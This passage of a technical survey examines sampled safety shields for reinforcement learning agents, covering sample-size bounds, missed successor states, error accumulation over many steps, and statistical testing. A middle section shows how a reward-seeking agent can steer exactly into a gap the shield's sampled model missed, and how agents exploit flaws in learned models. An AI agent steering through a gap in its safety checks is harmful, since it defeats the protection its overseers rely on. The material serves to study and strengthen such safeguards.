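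The number of samples per pair follows from the earlier formula for one successor, with p_min in place of ε and δ divided among the K transitions of the whole model:

n ≥ ln(K/δ) / p_min.

For K = 10,000 and p_min = δ = 0.01, this gives ln(1,000,000)/0.01, or about 1,382 samples per pair. With 99 per cent confidence, the samples include all 10,000 transitions. If they do, the sampled abstraction is sound, and the shield makes the agent surely safe provided the agent starts in the winning region.

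K is usually unknown too, but p_min limits it. The probabilities of a pair's successors add up to 1, so no pair can have more than 1/p_min successors, which is 100 here. The result depends on every possible transition having a probability of at least p_min. If one transition's true probability is 0.001, 1,382 samples miss it about 25 per cent of the time.

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses such a bound to answer questions about behavior with no time limit. Its method estimates the probability that a Markov chain, which is an MDP without a choice of action, ever reaches a goal state. A simulated run can stop once it reaches the goal, but it is hard to know when to give up on a run that has not. In the paper's example, a run moves back and forth between two states, t and u. If u had a very rare transition to the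 goal, the run would eventually take it, and the overall probability of reaching the goal would be 1 instead of 0.5. Without the bound p_min, no finite run can rule out such a transition.

With p_min = 0.01, each visit to a state with an exit from the set {t, u} has at least a 1 per cent chance of leaving the set. The probability of visiting that state 500 times without leaving is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If the run visits each state 500 times without leaving, the algorithm can therefore conclude with 99 per cent confidence that it never will.

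A run may pass through many sets that look like traps before it reaches a real one, and each of them is an opportunity for error. Daca and colleagues therefore require more visits each time a new candidate appears. For the i-th candidate, they require

kᵢ = ( i + log₂(1/δ) ) / log₂( 1/(1−p_min) )

visits to every state in the set. For p_min = δ = 0.01 this is about 528 visits for the first candidate and 69 more for each one after it. The probability of a wrong conclusion is then at most δ/2 for the first candidate, δ/4 for the second, and so on, which adds up to δ over any number of candidates. On a protocol model with 40 million states, the method took about 20 seconds, while the numerical algorithm in the PRISM model checker ran out of its 15 minutes. If the goal is an unsafe state, the same method can test whether a run that has been safe so far will remain safe.

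Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, extended the idea to systems with choices and opponents. They also tested the algorithm when it knows how many successors each pair has. It can then sample a pair until it has seen that many, so it knows for certain which successors exist. On 16 combinations of models and properties, the algorithm had 30 minutes to estimate the probability of reaching a goal. When it knew the number of successors, it narrowed the probability to an interval smaller than 0.1 in all 16 cases, compared with six when it knew only p_min.

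Chatterjee and colleagues use two card games to show why knowing the number of successors is so valuable. In the first, somebody removes one card from a deck of 52, and the player may look at one random card at a time. Once 51 different cards have appeared, the player can name the missing one with certainty. In the second, somebody adds a duplicate card instead, so the player can only compare how often each card turns up and always has some chance of being wrong. An engineer who does not know how many successors to expect can never be sure, as the first player can, that sampling has found them all.

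*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) quotes Daca and colleagues' observation that statistical guarantees require some information about the chain. The paper also describes earlier learning methods with guarantees for goals that have no time limit, including one that needs to know which transitions are possible and two that need p_min.

### Thin slices on a grid

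Daca and colleagues consider p_min a light assumption, and for many of their models it is. Chemists often know bounds on reaction rates, and the description of a randomized protocol includes its probabilities. But no one specifies the probabilities of a grid cell's successors in advance. If the system is deterministic and the engineer samples uniformly from a cell C, the probability of a successor C′ is the fraction of C from which the system lands in C′. This fraction depends on how the set of states reachable from C overlaps C′. A single reachable state in C′ is enough to make it a successor, so the overlap can be arbitrarily small.

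The bouncing ball of Brorholt and colleagues already has very thin slices. On the finer grid, a cell covers 0.01 metres of height and 0.01 metres per second of velocity. Take a cell well above the ground in which the ball is rising at 0.09 to 0.10 metres per second, and let the agent leave the ball alone for one control period of 0.1 seconds. With gravity at 9.81 metres per second squared, the height changes by

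0.1·v − 0.04905 metres,

which is a drop of between 0.03905 and 0.04005 metres. From almost everywhere in the cell, the ball ends three or four rows of cells further down. It ends five rows down only if it starts less than 0.05 millimetres above the bottom of its cell and at close to the lowest velocity. These starting states form a small triangle that covers one part in 8,000 of the cell, and 459 random samples all miss it with a probability of 94 per cent.

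The triangle shrinks to nothing as gravity decreases from 9.81 to 9.80, at which point the cell five rows down is no longer a successor. Gravity on Earth varies by more than 0.01 from place to place, so the list of successors depends on where on Earth the ball is. Missing this successor is probably harmless, since all of these rows are likely to lie in the winning region. But equally thin slices can occur at the edge of the region, where a missing successor would change the table.

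A given grid has finitely many cells and actions, so its successors have a smallest positive measure, which could serve as p_min. But to calculate it, the engineer would already have to know all the successors. A finer grid does not avoid the problem, because it has more lines for the reachable sets to cross. Some successors may also have measure 0. If x = 0.5 were the only state in A from which "run" led to B, uniform sampling would find B with probability 0, yet an agent could steer to exactly that state.

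Random disturbances can make almost-sure safety impossible. Suppose an engineer models the wind on a drone as a normally distributed push in every direction. Very strong gusts are then extremely unlikely but possible, so every cell is a successor of every other cell and the true winning region is empty. No shield can therefore make the drone almost surely safe in this model, and the engineer can only try to make a collision unlikely within a given number of steps. A sampled game for the same drone would probably still have a winning region, because the samples contain only the gusts the simulator drew.

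## How small misses add up over many steps

An engineer who cannot make an agent almost surely safe can still try to keep the probability of a violation small within a fixed number of steps T. The missed measure is more useful for this goal than for almost-sure safety. A violation requires a miss, so any upper bound on the probability of a miss within T steps also bounds the probability of a violation. There are two simple bounds of this kind, but each needs an assumption about the agent's run that the sampling guarantee does not provide.

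### Two bounds and their premises

Let q_t be the probability that a run has its first miss at step t. A run with a miss by step T has its first miss at exactly one of the steps from 1 to T, so

Pr( a miss by step T ) = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T.

If the probability of a miss at each step is at most ε, no q_t can exceed ε, and therefore

Pr( a miss by step T ) ≤ Tε.

This premise requires that at most a fraction ε of all runs have a miss at step 1, at most a fraction ε at step 2, and so on. The misses at different steps can be related in any way.

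The second bound has a stronger premise: after any history without a miss, the next step is a miss with probability at most ε. A run then gets through the first step without a miss with probability at least 1−ε. Of the runs that do, at least a fraction 1−ε also get through the second step. Multiplying these fractions over T steps gives

Pr( no miss by step T ) ≥ (1−ε)^T.

A history here is the sequence of cells visited and actions taken, including the action about to be taken. It cannot include the exact state, because in a deterministic system that would make the probability of a miss either 0 or 1.

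The second premise implies the first. The probability of a first miss at step t is the probability of reaching step t without a miss, multiplied by the probability of then missing at step t, and the second factor is at most ε. The stronger premise gives a better bound, because 1−(1−ε)^T is never more than Tε. The difference is negligible while Tε is small. When Tε is 0.01, the two bounds on the probability of a miss are 1 per cent and 0.995 per cent. When Tε is 1, the first bound gives no information, while the second limits the probability to about 63 per cent.

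### From the table to a run

The guarantee that m(C, a) ≤ ε for every pair concerns a freshly drawn state, so neither premise follows from it. To derive the second premise, the engineer has to assume that the agent's state within its current cell always has the same distribution as a fresh draw, whatever the history and whichever action comes next. Each step is then a miss with probability m(C, a) for the current pair, which is at most ε.

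Devonport and colleagues' bound of (1−ε)^T assumes that the steps are independent. Their proof can multiply the probabilities for the individual steps because it computes them under a product measure, which treats each step as an independent draw. In a real run of their deterministic system, only the starting state is drawn, and everything after that follows from the inputs.

Even if the assumption holds, the bound weakens quickly as the steps add up. The ship in Devonport and colleagues' example has two minutes to reach the dock and chooses an input every five seconds, which makes 24 steps. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent, with 99.9999 per cent confidence. The ship may do much better, and both trajectories they plot reach the dock without touching an obstacle. Guaranteeing a 99 per cent probability of success would require an ε of about 0.0004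 and, by their formula, about 5.6 million samples per pair instead of 23,655. If the computing time grew in proportion, building the model would take about six months instead of 18 hours.

The confidence level adds one more term. Consider the probability of a miss before the engineer has drawn any samples. With probability at most δ, the samples produce a table in which some pair exceeds ε, and in that case a miss may be certain. Otherwise every pair satisfies the bound and, if the premise holds, the probability of a miss is at most Tε. So in total

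Pr( a miss by step T ) ≤ δ + Tε.

Here δ covers all pairs at once. It does not grow with T, because the engineer draws the table only once, and it does not grow with the number of machines that share the table. If a thousand machines share one table and each runs for T steps, the probability that any of them has a miss is at most δ + 1000·Tε.

### Three versions of "run"

The two-cell example shows how much depends on the premises. Its definition leaves open where in A the state lands when "run" does not leave the cell. Here are three possibilities for x below 0.99:

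1. "Run" redraws x uniformly from A.
2. "Run" leaves x as it is.
3. "Run" raises x by 0.01.

In all three versions, "run" leads to B from the strip [0.99, 1) and from nowhere else in A. If the samples miss the strip, the missed measure is therefore 0.01 in each version. The probability that n samples miss it is also the same, 0.99ⁿ, and when they do, the engineer gets the same table, with A as the only recorded successor of "run". The engineer could tell which version is real from the exact end points of the simulated runs, but the table records only the cells they fall in.

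Suppose that this has happened, and that an agent starts from a uniformly random point in A and always chooses "run".

| Effect of "run" on x below 0.99 | Miss within 50 steps | Miss within 100 steps | Miss at step 51 if there was none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is redrawn uniformly in A | 39% | 63% | 1% |
| x stays fixed | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| x rises by 0.01 | 50% | 100% | 2% |

In the first version, x has an independent 0.01 chance of being in the strip at each step, so the probability of leaving A within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. The product measure describes this case, and the bound (1−ε)^T is exact.

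In the second version, a run that starts in the strip leaves A immediately, and any other run stays where it is forever. Both bounds hold but are far too pessimistic.

The third version violates the second bound. A run that starts in [0, 0.01) needs 99 steps to climb into the strip and leaves A at step 100, a run that starts in [0.01, 0.02) leaves at step 99, and so on. The first miss is equally likely at each step from 1 to 100, so each has a probability of 0.01 and the premise of Tε holds. Its bound is 50 per cent after 50 steps and 100 per cent after 100, which are the true values. No general bound that uses only this premise can be tighter.

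The premise of (1−ε)^T fails because a history without a miss narrows the range of possible values of x. If the agent is still in A after 50 steps, it cannot have started in the upper half of the cell, so x must now be in [0.5, 1). The strip makes up a fiftieth of that interval, so the probability of a miss at the next step is 2 per cent. After t−1 steps without a miss, this probability is 1/(101−t), which reaches 1 at step 100. The true probability of staying in A for 100 steps is therefore 0, although the bound puts it at 37 per cent or more.

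A thief trying to open a combination lock is in the same position as the third agent. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL*, a 2021 paper on approximate comparisons of probabilistic systems, compares a real padlock with an ideal one that nobody can open. It finds the real one unbreakable for the first 1,000 steps, up to an error of 1,001/99,001, or about 1.01 per cent. The denominator presumably comes from a thief who tries the 100,000 codes of a five-digit lock without repeating any, since 99,001 codes remain after 999 failures. Before the thief starts, each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the one that opens the lock. These chances add up to 1 per cent after 1,000 attempts and to certainty after 100,000. A thief who picked a code at random each time would still have a 37 per cent chance of being locked out after 100,000 attempts.

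The bound Tε holds in the third version only because of where the runs start. If the agent starts uniformly in [0.5, 1) instead of in the whole of A, with the same table and missed measure, it has a probability of 0.02 of a first miss at each of the first 50 steps, and it is certain to leave A by step 50. The bound Tε for 50 steps is only 50 per cent.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is a standard result in reinforcement learning on how errors in a model accumulate. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an agent that learns a finite MDP from experience and plans with the learned model. If every transition probability and average payoff in the model is within a small enough α of its true value, a policy earns nearly the same return over T steps in the model as in reality. How small α has to be depends on T, the number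 of states N, and the largest possible return G over T steps.

The proof has to deal with transitions so rare that the learned model may lack them, and it does so with the same sum as Tε:

1. Call a transition small if its probability is at most β. From any state there are at most N small transitions, so their total probability is at most βN.
2. The probability that a run of T steps uses any small transition is then at most T·βN. Such runs can be badly wrong in the model, but they are few.
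3. In all other runs, every transition has a probability above β, so an error of α changes it by at most a fraction α/β. Over T steps these changes multiply to a factor between (1−α/β)^T and (1+α/β)^T.
4. Setting β to the square root of α keeps both effects small, provided that α is small compared with 1/(NTG)².

The second step applies the bound Tε with βN in place of ε. Adding the probabilities does not require independence, although Kearns and Singh justify this step by citing "T independent opportunities" to use a small transition.

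The lemma requires more precision than a shield needs. Estimating a probability to within α takes a number of samples proportional to 1/α², and α has to shrink in proportion to 1/T², so the number of visits that Kearns and Singh require for each state grows with the fourth power of T. A shield needs only the set of successors that exist. Keeping Tε fixed means lowering ε in proportion to 1/T, so the number of samples needed for one successor grows only in proportion to T.

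In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) sharpened the result, and their argument leads to (1−ε)^T. They measure the overlap between two probability distributions by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and adding these up. The overlap ranges from 0, when the distributions have no state in common, to 1, when they are identical. If the model and the real system have an overlap of at least 1−ε after one step from any given state, their distributions after t steps have an overlap of at least (1−ε)^t, because each step preserves at least a fraction 1−ε of the remaining overlap.

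This applies to a shield whose model omits successors with total probability ε and divides that probability among the recorded ones. The overlap for one step is then 1−ε. If we count any miss as a move to a failure state that the system never leaves, the model never reaches that state with the table in use, so the real system is in it after T steps with probability at most 1−(1−ε)^T.

Lobel and Parr criticize earlier proofs for letting the model misplace a further share of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. The resulting error grows without limit, although no two distributions can differ by more than their whole probability. They work with discounted returns, where a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. Discounting has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1−γ at each step. If the rewards in the model are correct,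 their bound, as a share of the largest possible return, comes to

γε / (1 − γ + γε),

which is also the probability that a miss occurs before the run ends if each step is a miss with probability ε. For runs that last 36,000 steps on average and an ε of 0.0001, this is about 78 per cent. The original lemma would put the error at up to 3.6 times the largest possible return.

In discounted form, the error in the original lemma grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), the effective length of the run. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some learning methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the reward the agent may lose afterwards. Only the first factor matters for the probability of a first miss, which is why Tε contains T and not T². *Explicit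 Explore, Exploit, or Escape* (2021) extends the lemma to safety by applying it to the expected cost of violating a constraint. An accurate model then predicts that cost to within a tolerance, so the real cost can be as high as the tolerance even when the predicted cost is 0.

All these versions compare the model with reality state by state, and the premise has to hold at every state. This is reasonable for a finite MDP, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Grid cells do not have this property. In the third version of "run", the probability of moving from A to B depends on how long the agent has already been in A, so no single number describes it. The missed measure of 0.01 is only an average over the cell.

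Bian and Abate (2017) make the same requirement for systems with continuous states in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. They call two states ε-bisimilar if they look the same to an observer and each can match every move of the other, up to a probability of ε, by moving to a state that is again ε-bisimilar. The probability of any event observable within k steps then differs between the two states by at most 1−(1−ε)^k, and they show that this bound cannot be improved. Under a looser definition they discuss, which compares only single-step probabilities, the error bound for the probability of reaching a given set of states can rise to 1 in two steps, however small ε is.

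Some versions of the lemma need only an average of the error over states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves one in which the error at each state is weighted by how often the policy visits that state in the model. This resembles the premise of Tε, which also concerns the runs that actually occur. An average over states chosen by an engineer or another policy is not enough. The survey describes a version for this case, whose bound adds a term for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy under evaluation.

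### Without a time limit

As T grows, Tε passes 1 and (1−ε)^T approaches 0. Both bounds then allow any level of risk, including a certain violation. But an upper bound of 100 per cent is not evidence that the risk is high. In the second version of "run", the agent has a 1 per cent chance of a miss at the first step and none afterwards, so its risk over an infinite run is still 1 per cent.

Proving that a miss is certain takes a lower limit on the risk. Suppose that, after any history without a miss, step t is a miss with probability at least α_t. Then

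Pr( no miss by step T ) ≤ (1−α₁)(1−α₂)…(1−α_T) ≤ e^(−(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)).

If the sum of the α_t grows without limit, the right-hand side tends to 0, so a miss eventually happens with probability 1. This is the part of the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma that matters for a shield. By the classical second Borel–Cantelli lemma, if independent events have probabilities with an infinite sum, then infinitely many of them occur with probability 1. *On the Use of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma in Markov Chains* (2013) credits Lévy with the idea, in 1937, of using conditional probabilities in place of independence. *Recurrence and transience of Rademacher series* (2022) proves a version in which the lower bounds may fail on exceptional events whose probabilities have a finite sum.

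In the first version of "run", every α_t is 0.01 while the agent keeps running. The sum of the α_t is infinite, so a miss is certain, and it happens after 100 steps on average. In the second version, only the first α_t is positive.

The sum can also stay finite even when every step carries some risk of a miss. Suppose "run" redraws x, and a learning agent tries "run" at step t with probability 1/t² and otherwise rests, so that it experiments less and less. The probability of a miss at step t is then 0.01/t². These probabilities add up to about 0.016 over all steps, so the agent has a more than 98 per cent chance of never having a miss.

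If the agent tries "run" with probability 1/t instead, the sum is infinite and a miss is certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the probability of a miss reaches one half only after about 7×10²⁹ steps. At ten steps a second, that would take more than a hundred billion times the age of the universe. An engineer whose machine will run for ten years learns more from the sum after ten years than from whether the sum is infinite.

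A miss that is certain to happen need not lead to a violation, because some misses are harmless. But if misses keep occurring, and each has at least some fixed positive probability of leading to a violation regardless of what happened before, then by the same lemma a violation is also certain.

An engineer could in principle keep the total risk below 1 forever by periodically replacing the table with a better one. If ε on day d is proportional to 1/d² and δ shrinks in the same way, the terms δ + Tε for all days have a finite sum, which the engineer can make as small as they like. The premise would have to hold for every table, and the number of samples per day would have to grow slightly faster than d². After a year, a day's table would need more than 130,000 times as many simulations as the first.

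### A budget for one hour

The bouncing ball's controller acts at 10 Hz, or 36,000 steps an hour. The table below leaves out δ and assumes that the premise of (1−ε)^T holds.

| Missed measure ε | Tε | Guaranteed probability of no miss in one hour | Average time to the first miss if every step has probability ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 36 (no information) | 2×10⁻¹⁶ | 100 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.6% | 96.5% | 28 hours |
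| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0036% | 99.9964% | 3.2 years |

A table that covers 99.9 per cent of the measure of every cell guarantees only a 30 per cent probability of safety over 120 seconds, the length of a run in Brorholt and colleagues' model of the ball. Over an hour, the guaranteed probability is practically zero.

To guarantee 99 per cent for the hour, ε must be at most about 2.8×10⁻⁷. Both bounds give this value, because they barely differ when the risk is small. Take a modest abstraction with 10,000 cells and two actions, which makes 20,000 pairs, and a total δ of 0.01. By the formula for finding one successor, the number of samples per pair is

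ln( 20,000 / 0.01 ) / (2.8×10⁻⁷) ≈ 5×10⁷,

or about 10¹² simulations in all. Brorholt and colleagues' 19 minutes for the ball correspond to roughly 100,000 runs a second. At that speed, 10¹² runs would take about four months. For the 7.2 million pairs of their finer grid, the same calculation gives about 5×10¹⁴ runs, or more than 160 years on one computer of that kind.

The combined bound δ + Tε is 2 per cent in this example, so the engineer can claim 98 per cent in total. Reducing the bound to 1 per cent takes fewer samples if most of the reduction comes from δ rather than ε. Setting δ and Tε to 0.5 per cent each takes about 110 million samples per pair, while setting δ to 0.05 per cent and Tε to 0.95 per cent takes about 66 million.

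These sample counts are lower bounds because they account for only one possible missed successor per pair. To bound the total missed measure with 10,000 cells, Devonport and colleagues' formula requires about 2.5×10¹⁰ samples per pair, nearly 500 times as many. If each pair can reach at most 100 known cells, the formula requires about 3×10⁸.

Testing a finished table on fresh random points would again take about 10¹² runs, and a table built from a much smaller sample would probably fail the test for some of its 20,000 pairs.

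## How the agent's own behaviour changes the rate of misses

Uniform sampling within each cell measures ε for a state that is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell. An agent's states are rarely spread that evenly, because its policy and the system's dynamics determine where in a cell they fall. Misses can therefore make up a much larger or smaller share of its steps than ε.

Published accuracy figures also depend on which states were tested. Brorholt and colleagues checked their model of the bouncing ball on 100 million uniformly drawn states, taking a random action from each. With three sample points per dimension, the model contained the observed successor more than 99 per cent of the time on all but the coarsest grids. A ball in play does not visit states uniformly, so the model's accuracy during play could be higher or lower.

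### Correcting for where the agent goes

Take a cell C and an action a in a deterministic system, and let M be the set of states in C from which a causes a miss. Let ν be the density of the sampling distribution on C. The missed measure is the integral of ν over M, which is at most ε. Now let d be the density of the agent's state on the occasions when it is in C and takes action a. Suppose that for some number κ

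d(x) ≤ κ · ν(x) for every x in C.

Then

Pr( miss | the agent takes a in C ) = ∫_M d(x) dx ≤ κ · ∫_M ν(x) dx ≤ κε.

If the same κ holds for every cell and action, the agent's overall miss rate is at most κε, and the bound Tε for a run of T steps becomes Tκε. κ is at least 1 because both densities integrate to 1.

In the two-cell example, suppose the samples missed the strip [0.99, 1), and "run" from below 0.99 redraws x uniformly from [0.9, 1) instead of from the whole of A. An agent that starts in [0.9, 1) and keeps running has ten times the uniform density there, so κ is 10. Each "run" is a miss with probability 0.1, which equals κε. If "run" instead redraws x from [0, 0.1) and the agent starts there, κ is again 10, but no "run" is a miss. κ therefore limits how much a mismatch can raise the miss rate, but a large κ does not show that the rate rises.

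Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same ratio to bound the performance loss of a controller designed on a learned model. They take it over all states and actions at once, so even with uniform sampling it can be as large as the number of state-action pairs. A table whose every entry satisfies the bound ε avoids this factor, because only the agent's position within a cell matters, not how often it visits the cell. A single bound for the whole state space does not avoid it. Peper and colleagues' bound of 0.0935 covers 1,000 cells at once, so for an agent that stays in one of them κ is at least 1,000, and κε is far above 1.

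Reinforcement learning theorists call the ratio a concentrability coefficient. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a single-policy version from a much more demanding one that must hold for all policies. An engineer who wants a shield to work whatever the agent does needs the all-policy version. The single-policy version is enough for one trained agent, but the engineer can estimate it only after training.

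### An agent that can aim

No finite κ exists if the agent keeps returning to a single point. A single point has probability 0 under a uniform distribution, and no multiple of 0 can equal the positive probability that the agent is there. Controllers often behave this way, since many are meant to bring a system to a set value and hold it there. Even a controller that only keeps x within an interval of width 0.001 has a κ of at least 1,000 in a cell of width 1. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the corresponding limit for learning from a fixed dataset, which cannot support reliable improvement on its own if it never covers some states that the best policy visits.

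We can see what this means for a shield by adding a third action, "aim", to the two-cell example. "Aim" moves x to 0.995 from anywhere in A and, like the other two actions, makes x unsafe from B. In A, "run" leaves x unchanged if x is below 0.99 and moves it to B if x is 0.99 or above. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each "run" that starts with x at 0.9 or above, and nothing for anything else.

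Suppose again that the samples for "run" missed the strip. "Aim" always ends in A, so its entry in the sampled table is correct. The true table permits "rest" and "aim" in A, and the sampled table also permits "run". An agent that starts at x = 0.3 can earn a reward only by aiming and then running. It aims, runs and arrives in B after two steps, and the third step is unsafe. With a missed measure of 0.01, the bound Tε for two steps is 2 per cent, but the probability of a miss is 100 per cent.

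A narrower strip does not help if it still contains 0.995. Suppose the strip has width w around 0.995 and the engineer draws 459 samples, as before.

| Width of the strip, w | Missed measure if no sample hits it | Probability that no sample hits it | Probability that the agent then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 96% | 100% |

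As the strip shrinks, the missed measure falls by a factor of 100, but the agent's overall probability of failure rises from 1 per cent to 96 per cent. This is because samples are less likely to land in a thinner strip, while the agent still hits it every time.

Noise in the system does not limit κ for every policy, because κ concerns the states in which the agent chooses to run. If "aim" were imprecise and x landed uniformly within 0.001 of 0.995, an agent that aimed once and then ran would have a κ of 500, and it would hit a strip of width 0.0001 only 5 per cent of the time. But an agent that can observe x could aim repeatedly until x was exactly where it wanted, and only then run.

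### How reward leads to the gap

The agent in this example doesn't need to know about the shield or its faulty entry. A learner that tries actions at random will eventually aim and then run. Only this sequence earns a reward from x = 0.3, so the learner does it more often. It would do the same if the strip were harmless.

The example puts the reward and the error in the same place by design, but one reason to expect this in practice is that performance is often best close to a limit. In Brorholt and colleagues' cruise-control benchmark, a car must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, so a good driver spends its time near the edge of the winning region, where a missing successor is most likely to matter.

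They also measured how the objective affects how often the shield intervenes. When their shield blocks an action, it may permit several others, and they compared rules for choosing among these. Relative to a random choice, choosing for the lowest cost reduced the cost by 5.3 per cent and increased interventions by 29.1 per cent. Choosing for the fewest interventions reduced them by 15.3 per cent and raised the cost by 3.7 per cent. An intervention is not a miss, but these figures show that pursuing reward can lead an agent to attempt actions its shield blocks more often.

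The other reason applies to agents that plan with a learned model. A model fitted to the 459 runs would predict that "run" leaves x unchanged everywhere in A. Over 100 steps, it would predict a reward of 99 for aiming once and then running, whereas the real system gives a reward of 1 and then fails. The missing successor makes this plan attractive to the agent.

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where agents learn or plan in a learned model, call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the field's central vulnerability. *World Models* (2018) reports that an agent trained inside a learned model can easily find a policy that looks good there but fails in the real environment, usually because it visits states far from the training data. To make this harder, the paper uses a model that predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single one. The review *Offline Reinforcement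 Learning* (2020) explains the problem as a mismatch between distributions, because training fits the model to the states in the data but planning queries it on the states the new policy would visit.

Ross and Bagnell expect the worst case to be likely, because the model may greatly underestimate costs in a region the data rarely cover, and the learned policy is then "encouraged to visit" it. They tested this on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state, fitting models to data from three sources: noisy points along the desired path, an expert controller, and the same controller with added noise. In each of two hovering tasks, a controller based on fixed data flew well with only one of the three sources. When Ross and Bagnell kept adding data from the learned controller's own flights, it eventually flew well with all three.

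*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real system ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that, if policies may change over time in any way, two models always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. However, the difference in value may be tiny, and training may never find the reversal. *Dream-MPC* (2026) shows that exploitation does not always occur. In 30 test episodes on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the model's predicted returns differed little from the actual ones. The paper suggests that this is probably because the agent planned only a few steps ahead and replanned at every step.

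The comparison with shields holds only partly, because Brorholt and colleagues' agents learn in the full simulator and use the sampled model only for the shield. A successor missing from that model therefore cannot inflate the reward they experience. Its only effect is that the shield fails to stop them, so they go to the gap if doing so earns a real reward.

### Errors that change later states

The same kind of mismatch arises in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose the agent's action differs from the expert's with an average probability of ε on the states the expert visits over T steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the agent's extra cost can grow with the square of T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states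 the theorem for costs between 0 and 1 per step, in which case the agent's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

As in the simulation lemma, one factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the copy can err, and the other from the number of steps the loss can last afterwards. The loss can last because one wrong action can take the copy to states missing from the training data because the expert never visited them. The bound can be exact. For example, a copy that errs only at the first step, with probability Tε, has an average error rate of ε. If that error causes a loss of 1 at every step and the expert's loss is 0, the expected loss is Tε times T, or T²ε.

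*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the case in which every step has the same error rate and the copy never recovers. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected loss in this case is about 4.9 steps, while the bound is 10.

A shielded agent can get lost in the same way. After a miss, it may be in a cell like B, where the table permits no action. But only the first factor of T affects the probability of a miss.

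For the copy, the remaining bound Tε limits the probability of a first error without any further assumption. Until that error, the copy does exactly what the expert would do, so it visits the states on which the researchers measured ε. For a shield, even the first miss can be far more likely than Tε, as "aim" shows, because no agent's run produces the engineer's uniform samples.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for an ε measured on the states the copy visits. If a single error adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uTε. An engineer could likewise measure the miss rate on the states that a shielded agent visits. This removes κ from the bound, but the result applies only to that agent, and further training can change which states it visits.

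### Training can also lead away from the gap

If the agent's penalty for a violation in the "aim" example is more than 1, aiming and running is no longer worthwhile. An agent that learns in the real system or an accurate simulator will then give it up after some failures. Brorholt and colleagues expected something similar, so they tested their shields with an agent that acts at random. They write that a trained agent may have learned to act safely and "not challenge the shield as much".

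A penalty deters an agent only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. In the bouncing-ball model, each hit adds 1 to the agent's loss, and letting the ball die adds a further penalty of 1,000. A strategy that avoids one hit per run but raises the probability of a dead ball by 1 in 2,000 therefore lowers the expected loss. With this penalty and no shield, Brorholt and colleagues' tool learned a near-optimal strategy that was not safe. Higher penalties made their unshielded agents safer but didn't guarantee safety.

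The size of the penalty does not change the behaviour of an agent that plans with the faulty model. The model contains no transitions out of A, so the agent expects never to incur the penalty.

### One shield under several agents

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to run one sampled shield under several policies and compare the violation rates. The closest is by Heck and colleagues, whose shields use an exactly known model and therefore have no misses. They tested a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random. One of their shields blocks an action only if it adds more than a set amount to the risk of eventually reaching a bad state, so small permitted risks can add up.

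In the larger of two drone-delivery models, with a safety threshold of 0.05, the probability of reaching a bad state under this shield was 0.000 for the greedy agent, 0.014 for the timid one and 0.101 for the random one. With a threshold of 0.2, the greedy agent's probability rose to 0.139, the highest of the three, while the other two stayed the same. Testing with a random agent therefore does not always show the worst case. In a power-management model, the shield blocked nothing, so the three agents' probabilities of 0.479, 0.063 and 0.131 reflect only their own behaviour.

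*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies shields whose model improves as the agent explores. In most environments, these shields allowed about as many violations as an "oracle" shield. In an aircraft environment, the agent earned slightly more reward under the adaptive shield by taking slightly more risk. These tests do not isolate the effect of the policy, because the shield and the policy changed together.

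## What tests of sampled shields have found

An engineer can run the shielded agent many times and count how often it fails, instead of deriving the risk from the table. The developers of lattice-based shields rely on such tests because sampling at lattice points gives no ε or δ. Brorholt and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2023 paper that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach", and they offer statistical evidence instead.

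### Counting violations in whole runs

Statistical model checking simulates complete runs of a system and computes a confidence interval for the share of runs that have some property. To test a shielded agent, an engineer fixes a policy, a distribution of starting states and a horizon, simulates n independent runs, and counts those that reach an unsafe state.

Let v be the probability that a run is unsafe. The probability that all n runs are safe is (1−v)ⁿ. If v were greater than 1−α^(1/n), this probability would be less than α. After n runs without a violation, the engineer can therefore claim, with confidence 1−α, that

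v ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

For large n, the right-hand side is close to ln(1/α)/n. At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln 20 is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. After a thousand clean runs, the risk per run could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and after a million, about three in a million. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

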